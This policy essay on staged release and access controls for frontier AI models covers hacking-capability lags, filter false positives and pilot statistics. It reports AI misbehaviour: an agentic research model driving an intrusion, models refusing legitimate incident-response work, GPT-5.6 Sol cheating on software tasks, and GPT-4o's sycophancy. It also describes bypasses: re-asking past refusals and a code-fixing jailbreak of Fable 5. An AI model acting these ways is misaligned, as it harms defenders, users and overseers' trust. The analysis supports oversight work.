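Both blocks relied mainly on location, which is much easier to disguise than a professional record. Ordinary people also wanted to use ChatGPT every day. Few teachers or clerks need a model that can break into a power grid, so ordinary users put less pressure on a gate around that capability. Releasing Fable 5 to everyone may have reduced the pressure further, because more than 95% of sessions triggered no filter, and in those sessions users had little reason to want Mythos 5.

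### When the gate stops the wrong people

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The company's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The hosted models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that it ran on its own machines.

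According to Commey, OpenAI later identified one of its own research models, which was undergoing internal security tests with reduced safeguards, as the main driver of the intrusion. The attacking agent therefore had weaker safeguards than the models that refused to help the defenders. Running GLM 5.2 in-house also kept the evidence within the company.

The case comes from Hugging Face's own account. The company didn't name the providers whose models refused, and nobody has published how often such models refuse legitimate incident work. Still, some refusals of this kind are almost unavoidable. Suppose a million Fable 5 sessions include 100 with malicious intent. If the filters interrupt 5% of sessions, the upper limit Anthropic gives, that is 50,000 interruptions. Even if they catch all 100 malicious sessions, 499 of every 500 interruptions affect a harmless user. Anthropic acknowledges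 making the filters stricter than it would like so it could release the model quickly.

The verification programmes should reduce this problem, because investigating attacks is an approved use. But someone whose systems are under attack can't wait two days for a decision, let alone two weeks. So a company has to apply before it needs access, and a small company may not know to. Commey suggests either keeping a tested open-weight model ready for emergencies or having providers offer an emergency mode for responders they have already identified, with strict logging and a review afterwards. Even after approval, Anthropic and OpenAI both warn, their safeguards may block legitimate work.

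People whom the gate wrongly excludes also need a way to challenge the decision. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers but objects that each company makes up its own. It asks who sets the criteria and what recourse rejected applicants have. Anthropic now publishes detailed criteria and lets people reapply after seven days, but it reviews the new application itself and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* proposes that an independent body certify the tiers instead.

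Shevlane anticipated the worry that structured access would concentrate power in a few companies. He answered that governments could set the rules that developers enforce, much as they require shops to refuse alcohol to children. He also doubted that publishing models spreads power evenly, because organisations that already have money, data or legal authority can often do more with them.

A developer can limit access to a group of users only if it can check who belongs to that group. Techzine reported that Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone in June because it had no ready way to tell which users were foreign nationals.

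### Whom each check binds

A leaky gate may still stop most people, because few will spend much effort getting past it. Commey's analysis separates opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, from sophisticated ones, who look for another route. He assumes that default safeguards can deter the first group even when the second can remove them. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but the reported leak of Mythos Preview fits his assumption, since a few enthusiasts got in and there is no sign that the general public followed.

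The checks don't all bind the same people. The judgements below follow from how each one works and from the cases above.

| Check | Whom it is likely to stop | Who can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Block by location | People with little need for the service | Motivated ordinary users |
| Filter on requests | Most people with ordinary accounts, including some legitimate ones | People with the skill and time to find a jailbreak |
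| Photo ID | People who won't attach their name to a request, and those already banned | Customers of resellers, and people with a clean record |
| Proof of professional work | Amateurs and newly invented companies | Dishonest staff at approved organisations |
| Logging and revocation | Anyone who needs access for a long time | Anyone who needs only one success, or has already copied what they wanted |

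The teacher and the clerk who adopt AI on their own appear mostly in the middle column. They may get round a location block if they want a chatbot badly enough, but they are unlikely to find a jailbreak or pose as a penetration-testing firm. The threat to the developer's gate around the most dangerous capabilities therefore comes from a small number of determined people, not from user-led diffusion.

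For those people, the value of stopping leaks depends on what else they could use. Commey treats each route to a capability as independent, with a constant chance of opening at any moment. The actor gets the capability through whichever route opens first. If λ_j is the rate for route j, the rates add up, and the average wait is

E[T] = 1 / (λ_1 + λ_2 + …).

Suppose a criminal group would wait an average of two years for a leak (a rate of 0.5 a year) and one year for a substitute (a rate of 1 a year). With both routes open, the average wait is 1/1.5 years, or eight months. Stopping every leak lengthens it to a year, a gain of four months. If the substitute would take four years on average instead, stopping every leak lengthens the wait from 16 months to 48, a gain of 32 months, which is eight times as large.

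## How soon a substitute appears

Stopping leaks gains little time if a good substitute is about to appear anyway. The fourth premise therefore depends on how far rivals trail a restricted model. Researchers usually measure this gap by comparing closed models with open-weight ones.

### A substitute for whom, and for what

Whether a model counts as a substitute depends on the user and the task. Free models already write well enough for fraudulent emails, but a gang that wants a model to break into a company's network without human help may not find an open-weight model that is good enough.

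People with the same aim also differ in what they can do with a model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes possible attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Experienced hackers with rented servers and a year to spare can make do with a weaker model than a beginner with a laptop and a free weekend would need, because they can correct its mistakes.

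An open-weight model can therefore be good enough for a particular attack while it still trails the best closed models. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, gives an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public before users received the updates containing them, so anyone who could work out the flaw from a fix could attack browsers that still had it.

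### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a new capability becomes widely available. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Hospitals can repair their software, for example, and governments can stockpile protective equipment.

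Toner thinks trying to contain a capability indefinitely is a mistake. A rule about one fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more systems as that capability gets cheaper, while a rule about the most advanced models at any moment covers only a few very expensive systems. Toner compares restricting a fixed capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where building one took less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

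Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why capabilities get cheaper without the leaders losing their lead. Let i be the amount a developer spends on computing power for training and p the performance of the resulting model. In year t,

p = f_t(i), with f_{t+1}(i) > f_t(i).

Better chips and methods mean that the same money buys more performance each year. A given level of performance therefore costs less over time, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A developer who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model (the performance effect).

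Epoch AI estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If the price of computing stayed constant, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $17 million a year later, $2.8 million after two years and under $500,000 after three. A leader who spent $100 million again a year later would get a model that would have cost $600 million with the previous year's methods.

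Pilz and colleagues divide developers into large investors, secondary developers such as companies that train models for their own products, and individuals or academics with little computing power. New capabilities reach the large investors first and the others later. The leaders' advantage shrinks only where extra performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better program would hardly matter. Writing scam emails is probably close to the point where improvement stops being useful, but breaking into well-defended networks is not.

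When a large investor publishes a model's weights, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it. A small company can then get, in a day, a capability it could not otherwise have afforded for years.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying when a capability becomes widely available and by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier so that preparation can start sooner. She warns that the buffer may still be too short, for instance if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also argue for adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They point out that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced systems, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

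### What the measured lags are

Epoch AI has measured the lag in overall capability twice and in cyber capability once. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured the cyber lag, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each new kind.

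| Source and date | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall capability since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall capability since January 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber capability | 4 to 7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Agents' work, such as coding and web research | 5 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 |
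| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index of overall capability. In October 2025 it compared the best closed and open-weight scores over time and measured how many months separated them. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, counted as level with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with 125 points against 126. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three and a half months, but the estimate was uncertain, and its 90% confidence interval ran from about one month to just over five. At times there was no gap, as when Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was on par with the best closed model until September 2024.

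In May 2026 Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day of the year. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag therefore includes the wait between open-weight releases. If a model is three months behind when it comes out and no better open-weight model follows for two months, the lag grows to five months.

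The four-month average also depends on a rule that favors open-weight models. Epoch AI refitted its index many times on resampled test scores and treated an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. If it had required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. The best closed models were 8 points ahead on average. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress.

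The same data can therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months. The increase from three months to four is not good evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because Epoch AI changed its method and four months lies within the earlier confidence interval.

Cloutier and colleagues think open-weight models are catching up faster. These models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5 on tests of agents' work and six months to pass GPT-5.2. They report that the time to catch up has halved with each of three generations since 2022. Three generations are too few to establish a rule, especially since Cloutier and colleagues chose when each one began and which tests represented it.

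### How AISI tested hacking

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve 18 of them. Another 25 suited people with one to three years' experience, 19 suited people with three to ten years, and eight needed an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

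GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. But the expert level has only eight tasks, so one more success raises a model's score there by 12.5 percentage points.

The second kind of test used simulated company networks. In one, a model had to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has fewer networks than tasks. A model may also stall because it cannot carry out a long plan rather than because it cannot hack.

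No staff defended the networks, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended bank. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The open-weight models were cheaper. At developers' advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help only if V4-Pro sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls. Safeguards were little obstacle, since V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and AISI got round this by asking again.

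The lag appears to have shrunk to four to seven months, from the six to ten months that AISI's internal tests found for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's later figure is six to seven months, but it comes from a different set of tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so the lag hasn't necessarily grown again.

AISI warns against adding the average lag of four to seven months to April 2026 to predict that an open-weight model would match Claude Mythos Preview between August and November. Its comparison covers closed models up to February 2026, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. An average lag does not predict how long open-weight developers will take to repeat an unusually large jump. Mythos Preview was about six months old when Epoch AI published its October figure, so that figure doesn't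 show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with it.

An assessment by the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives another reason for caution about short estimates. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still well behind the strongest closed American models.

### Why private tests give longer lags

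Developers can prepare a model for a public benchmark, much as a learner driver can practise the examiner's exact route, so the model may do better on the benchmark than on unfamiliar tasks. The questions may end up in the model's training data, or the developer may train the model on exercises that closely resemble them. This is much harder when the questions are private.

Every developer can do this, so it shortens the measured lag only if open-weight developers do it more. Epoch AI thinks this is plausible, because open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. Those lower scores could also arise because testers who want to keep their questions secret may avoid the developer's own servers and use another company's. If that company runs the model badly, the score will be too low.

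Cloutier and colleagues found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. Even Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, says the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The longer lags from private tests are probably the better guide for judging a restriction on dangerous capabilities, because a real target is unlikely to resemble a public benchmark. An attacker with enough skill could shorten the lag by training an open-weight model for the specific task.

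### From published weights to actual use

The lag between release dates doesn't show when ordinary people can use a capability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) announced the model on 16 July. The company made it available immediately through its apps and API, and released the weights eleven days later. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked second only to Fable 5 on a test of agents doing office work.

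Few people could run Kimi K3 themselves. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), about fifty times what a top gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with vLLM's free software, includes a configuration for eight, which is still far beyond a home computer.

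| Route to Kimi K3 | When it opened | What the user needs | Who can refuse the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI's app or API | 16 July | An account | Moonshot AI |
| Another company's servers | 27 July at the earliest | An account | That company |
| The user's own servers | 27 July | At least eight accelerators, preferably 64 | Nobody, after the download |

Someone with only a gaming computer has to wait for a smaller model that performs as well as the best current models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from six to twelve months earlier. It added that the real delay might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

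More recently, the investor Tunguz estimated that a model with similar performance runs on a laptop within three to four months and on a phone about 23 months later. The phone figure comes from Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which matched GPT-4o on a test of short programming problems. That single test is old and fairly easy, so the result is weak evidence about ability in hacking or biology, where a small model may have too little knowledge to be useful.

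### How ordinary users shorten the wait

Most people don't need to run a model themselves, because they can pay a company to run it for them. On the day Kimi K3's weights came out, vLLM announced in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) that its software could run the model on both Nvidia and AMD chips. Hosting companies therefore didn't have to write that software before offering the model.

User-led diffusion gives companies a reason to host a substitute quickly, because hosting a cheap model is good business when many people want one for coding or paperwork. Cloutier and colleagues report that one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The same servers can run a malicious customer's requests, so a criminal who could never afford 64 accelerators can rent a share of them for a few minutes.

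Hosting companies can still check customers and filter requests, but each makes its own rules. If nine out of ten refuse to help with an attack, the attacker can go to the tenth. With a closed model such as Fable 5, Anthropic can require the same filters wherever people use it.

Products such as Cursor also spread open-weight models, sometimes without their users knowing. Such products usually give people less freedom than direct access does, because the product's maker decides what the model can do. They therefore probably matter more for the spread of everyday uses than for misuse.

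Price can slow this down. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets* notes that this was not a discount price, unlike DeepSeek R1's in 2025. Still, a 2,000-token reply costs only three cents, and prices fall quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance drops by a factor of about five to ten each year. At that rate, performance that costs $15 today would cost $1.50 to $3 a year later.

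User-led diffusion therefore weakens the developer's control over access, but only indirectly. Teachers and clerks pay for hosting that makes substitutes easier to use. This effect comes mostly after somebody has published the weights, so it shortens the wait more for people without their own servers than for a well-funded group.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

All of these measurements may understate the closed developers' real lead, because the best closed models are not always on sale. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index leaves out models without enough public test results, and that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models. Even a released model may have existed for months beforehand. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing GPT-4's training before releasing it. If a closed developer waits seven months to release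 a model and an open-weight model catches up four months after that, the real lead is eleven months.

This objection is right about who is ahead, but a longer lead doesn't automatically give defenders more time. While a finished model stays inside the company, a hospital or a software maker can't use it to find flaws. The extra months help defenders if the company gives them early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or at least warns them what is coming.

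Holding a model back may also lengthen the lag before a substitute appears. Rivals study released models and can train on their outputs (distillation), and both are harder if they can't use the model. Lags measured on models that anyone could buy might therefore underestimate the lag for a model that only 50 organisations could use. Nobody has tested this, and rivals can also reach the same capability independently.

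Another closed model may arrive as a substitute before any open-weight one does. Epoch AI dates the release of GPT-5.5 to 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counts both models among the largest jumps it has seen. GPT-5.5 may have been a good substitute almost at once for a security team that OpenAI had approved, but it was a worse one for a criminal because OpenAI's filters and account checks still applied.

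Open-weight developers don't face the same outside checks as closed ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk covered closed models but not open-weight ones. So whether a capable model's weights come out in four months or ten can depend on the company's own policy, such as the ethics committee approval that DeepSeek introduced in December 2026.

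A developer that restricts a model to give defenders time should plan for the short end of the range, which is about four months on AISI's figures. It should plan for less if a known open-weight model is already good enough for the attack it fears. Being ready early costs money, but if defenders are late, they could face the attack without the protection the restriction was meant to give them time to build.

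## Learning from a small group, and turning back

The fifth premise is that a restriction gains too little time for anyone to learn or prepare. But learning may not need much time, because a developer can start finding out on the first day whether a model's filters work.

How much the developer learns from a stage depends on how it sets the stage up. A useful stage exposes only a few people, is observed closely enough to reveal problems, and can be stopped. Suppose a city tries a new ticket app on one bus route before using it everywhere. Starting with one route limits how many passengers a fault could strand. The city also has to read the complaints, or it will learn little from the trial. And it has to keep the old ticket machines so that it can drop the app if the trial goes badly.

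### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs and stay roughly on topic. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest version for fake news, spam and impersonation, so at first it published only the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million parameters. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

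Unusually, OpenAI's early release stages limited what people could do with GPT-2 rather than how many people could get it, because anyone could download each version as it came out. Meanwhile, a few research groups studied the larger versions privately.

OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes a study in which researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last increase in size therefore added much less credibility than the one before it, which was a reason to think releasing the largest version would add little risk.

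Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the text generated by the largest version, but the company thought the detector was too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had so far found no strong evidence of misuse.

Critics said OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected it wanted publicity. Hugh Zhang argued in the online magazine The Gradient that OpenAI should publish the model, partly because people learn to distrust fakes once they know how easy fakes are to make, as they had with edited photographs. Researchers outside the chosen groups also couldn't check OpenAI's claims, because they didn't have the model.

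In August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own version of GPT-2. It was the same size as OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released 75 days later. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. After that, OpenAI could no longer keep such a model from the public, but it could still study its own before releasing it.

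The finding about misuse is weaker than it looks. A downloaded model sends nothing back to its developer, so OpenAI had to look for signs of misuse in places such as online forums, where careful spammers don't usually discuss their methods. OpenAI could stop the release, but it couldn't recall any version it had already published.

### How many conversations a pilot needs

With a hosted model the developer can watch more closely, and simple probability shows how long it has to watch. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, independently of one another. The chance that n conversations pass without the fault is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the developer needs

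1 − (1 − p)^n = 0.95, or (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and when p is small the denominator is very close to −p, so

n ≈ 3/p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also means that a developer who sees no sign of a fault in n conversations can be 95% confident only that the fault's rate is below about 3/n.

Suppose a model causes some harm in one of every million conversations. The developer then needs about 3 million conversations to be likely to see at least one case. A pilot with 20 partners, each with 500 staff who hold 10 conversations a day, produces 100,000 a day and takes 30 days to reach that total. A public service with a billion conversations a day reaches it in under five minutes, but the harm occurs about 1,000 times on the first day.

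| How often the fault appears | Time the pilot needs | Time the public service needs | Cases in the public service on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 conversations | 7 hours | 3 seconds | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 30 days | 4 minutes | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 8 years | 7 hours | 10 |

A pilot of this size therefore finds common faults within a day but can't realistically find very rare ones. Four months is long enough to find a fault that occurs in one in a million conversations, but not one that is a hundred times rarer.

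The speed at which a fault appears in the public service is also deceptive, because somebody still has to recognise it. If that takes three days after the first case, the public service will produce about 3,000 more cases in that time, while the pilot will probably produce none. A fault takes longer to appear in the pilot, but the developer has time to understand it before many people have suffered from it.

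Poor observation also makes the pilot longer. If staff recognise only one case in ten, the developer needs about 30/p conversations, and the 30-day pilot takes 300 days.

### People who are missing from the pilot

The calculation assumes that the pilot's conversations resemble the public's, but trusted partners use the model differently from later users. Suppose one in 1,000 of the public's conversations is with someone in a mental-health crisis, and a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one in 1,000 of those. The overall rate is then one in a million. If the partners are software companies whose staff use the model to write code, their conversations may never involve such a crisis, in which case the fault won't appear however long the pilot lasts.

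Malicious users are missing too, often because the developer chose partners to exclude them. Developers partly make up for this with red-teaming, in which experts or programs attack the model to find weaknesses. Before previewing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attacks, and outside experts kept testing during the preview. A skilled attacker can find a weakness that millions of ordinary conversations would not reveal, so the rule of three doesn't apply to red-teaming. But red-teamers can miss harms that nobody thought to look for, including those that arise when the user means well.

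A developer can get a more representative pilot by choosing users at random, as phone makers do when they test updates. If 1% of the public had the new model, they would have 10 million conversations with it a day. The developer would probably see a one-in-a-million fault within about seven hours, and there would be about 10 cases on the first day, instead of the 1,000 expected if everyone had the model.

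A random sample is usually better than a list of partners for an ordinary chatbot. But if a model can break into a power grid, a random sample is much riskier because it may include someone who wants to do that. Trusted partners are then safer, though the developer will learn less from them about the public.

### Executive Order 14409 and the GPT-5.6 preview

In 2026 the American government began to take part in staged deployment. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

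Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners together with the government. Commentators often shorten this to 30 days before release, as De Mooy (2026) does in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. But the order describes access for the government first and then for the trusted partners, and it sets no length for the partners' stage. It also creates no power to license models, so on paper only the developer can stop the rollout, though the government may observe it.

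OpenAI went through a similar process before the framework existed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. No American AI company had received such a request before a launch. Axios' source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure of the safeguards.

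The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). To clear customers, OpenAI shared their names with the government and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions.

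On 7 July, OpenAI announced the public launch date. It was also expanding the preview worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Everyone could use the models from 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

If each of the 20 companies had used GPT-5.6 as much as the partners in the hypothetical pilot, they would have held about 1.1 million conversations by 7 July, enough for a two-in-three chance of seeing a one-in-a-million fault at least once. The group was also small by OpenAI's standards. OpenAI had collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026). Ten times as many partners, each using the model equally heavily, would produce the same number of conversations in a tenth of the time.

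But the 13 days were not the only chance to learn. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes the head of a design company who had been testing GPT-5.6 for months. Outside experts can also find common faults without a large group of users. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR was reassured that OpenAI currently seemed to be detecting such behaviour, but warned that later models might hide it better.

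OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after its exchanges with the administration, and he praised the government's technical ability. This is some evidence that the staging led to improvements. But Altman didn't list the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much they mattered or whether the 20 companies contributed to them.

One purpose of the preview was to find out whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. That problem remained at launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol's safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they may hinder legitimate users. OpenAI let people retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

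### Arguments over the government's role

The best argument for government involvement is that a company has a financial interest in calling its model safe. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that private companies shouldn't decide what risks society bears, and that truly dangerous models probably need public oversight. Government testers may also know about threats that a company doesn't, and can use classified information to decide what to test.

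Even some opponents of the current arrangement accept part of this. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress accepts that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure and review by the courts. It objects to a president doing so in secret and without clear authority from Congress. Its hypothetical example is an administration that, before an election, names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee.

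Another objection is that developers don't know what they have to do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that even the administration doesn't seem to know which safety practices would make it comfortable with a broad release. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was using existing legal powers as "a backdoor licensing regime".

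The administration rejects that description. A White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. This matches the executive order. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, so it had reason to think that refusing would hurt it.

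Staging also disadvantages people outside the group. OpenAI complained that the preview kept its best tools from users, including those who defend computer systems. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says the model is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, each week of delay withholds more help from defenders than from attackers. OpenAI also wanted to sell the model, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

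The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and didn't publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers.

The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train for them and attackers could learn from them. But it could publish the rules for choosing partners, the length of each stage and the kinds of finding that would delay a release, none of which would reveal the test questions. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 could have failed its preview. If no result would have changed the launch date, the preview delayed the release and allowed some testing, but provided no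 real option to stop.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a developer with clear rules may find it hard to turn back. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can easily change it but doesn't yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

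Collingridge's example was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Decades later everyone could see the traffic and pollution, but by then people had arranged their homes and jobs around driving.

Staged deployment is one way to escape the dilemma, because the developer learns about the model's effects while few people depend on it. User-led diffusion makes this harder, because individuals can build a model into their work, or grow fond of it, without waiting for their employer to buy it, so dependence can begin soon after release. The provider of a hosted model can still switch it off within hours, however many people use it, but may not be able to withstand the reaction.

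### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with them too readily and praised bad ideas, and it could encourage their anger or support impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about half a billion weekly users at the time.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The public therefore had the update for three or four days.

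The company had first tried the update on a small share of ordinary users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, reports that these users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because the measurements looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy.

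Adding more users of the same kind wouldn't have helped. People often enjoy flattery, so a flattering model will score highly in a trial that measures whether they like its answers. The update had also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which OpenAI thought had contributed to the problem. The option to stop worked much better than observation before release.

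OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Some users complained that the new model was worse for their work or writing, and others said they had lost something like a friend. Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and the company did so within days.

People had been using GPT-4o for almost 15 months by then, so the case fits Collingridge's account of dependence. But it isn't strong evidence that a company would restore a dangerous model if users protested. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o mainly to simplify its product, not because of an urgent safety problem, and had little to lose by restoring it.

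The dependence also faded. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. The share among paying customers must have been higher, because only they could choose it. Some of them protested again, but this time the company went ahead. A developer may therefore be able to withdraw a popular model if it gives people a replacement and enough time to switch. This is little help when a dangerous fault forces the developer to act the same day.

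### The Fable 5 withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received the US government's order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw.

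Researchers at Amazon had found the flaw, a way around Fable 5's filters. The method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the security flaws in it. Fable 5 then identified several vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code that demonstrated an attack.

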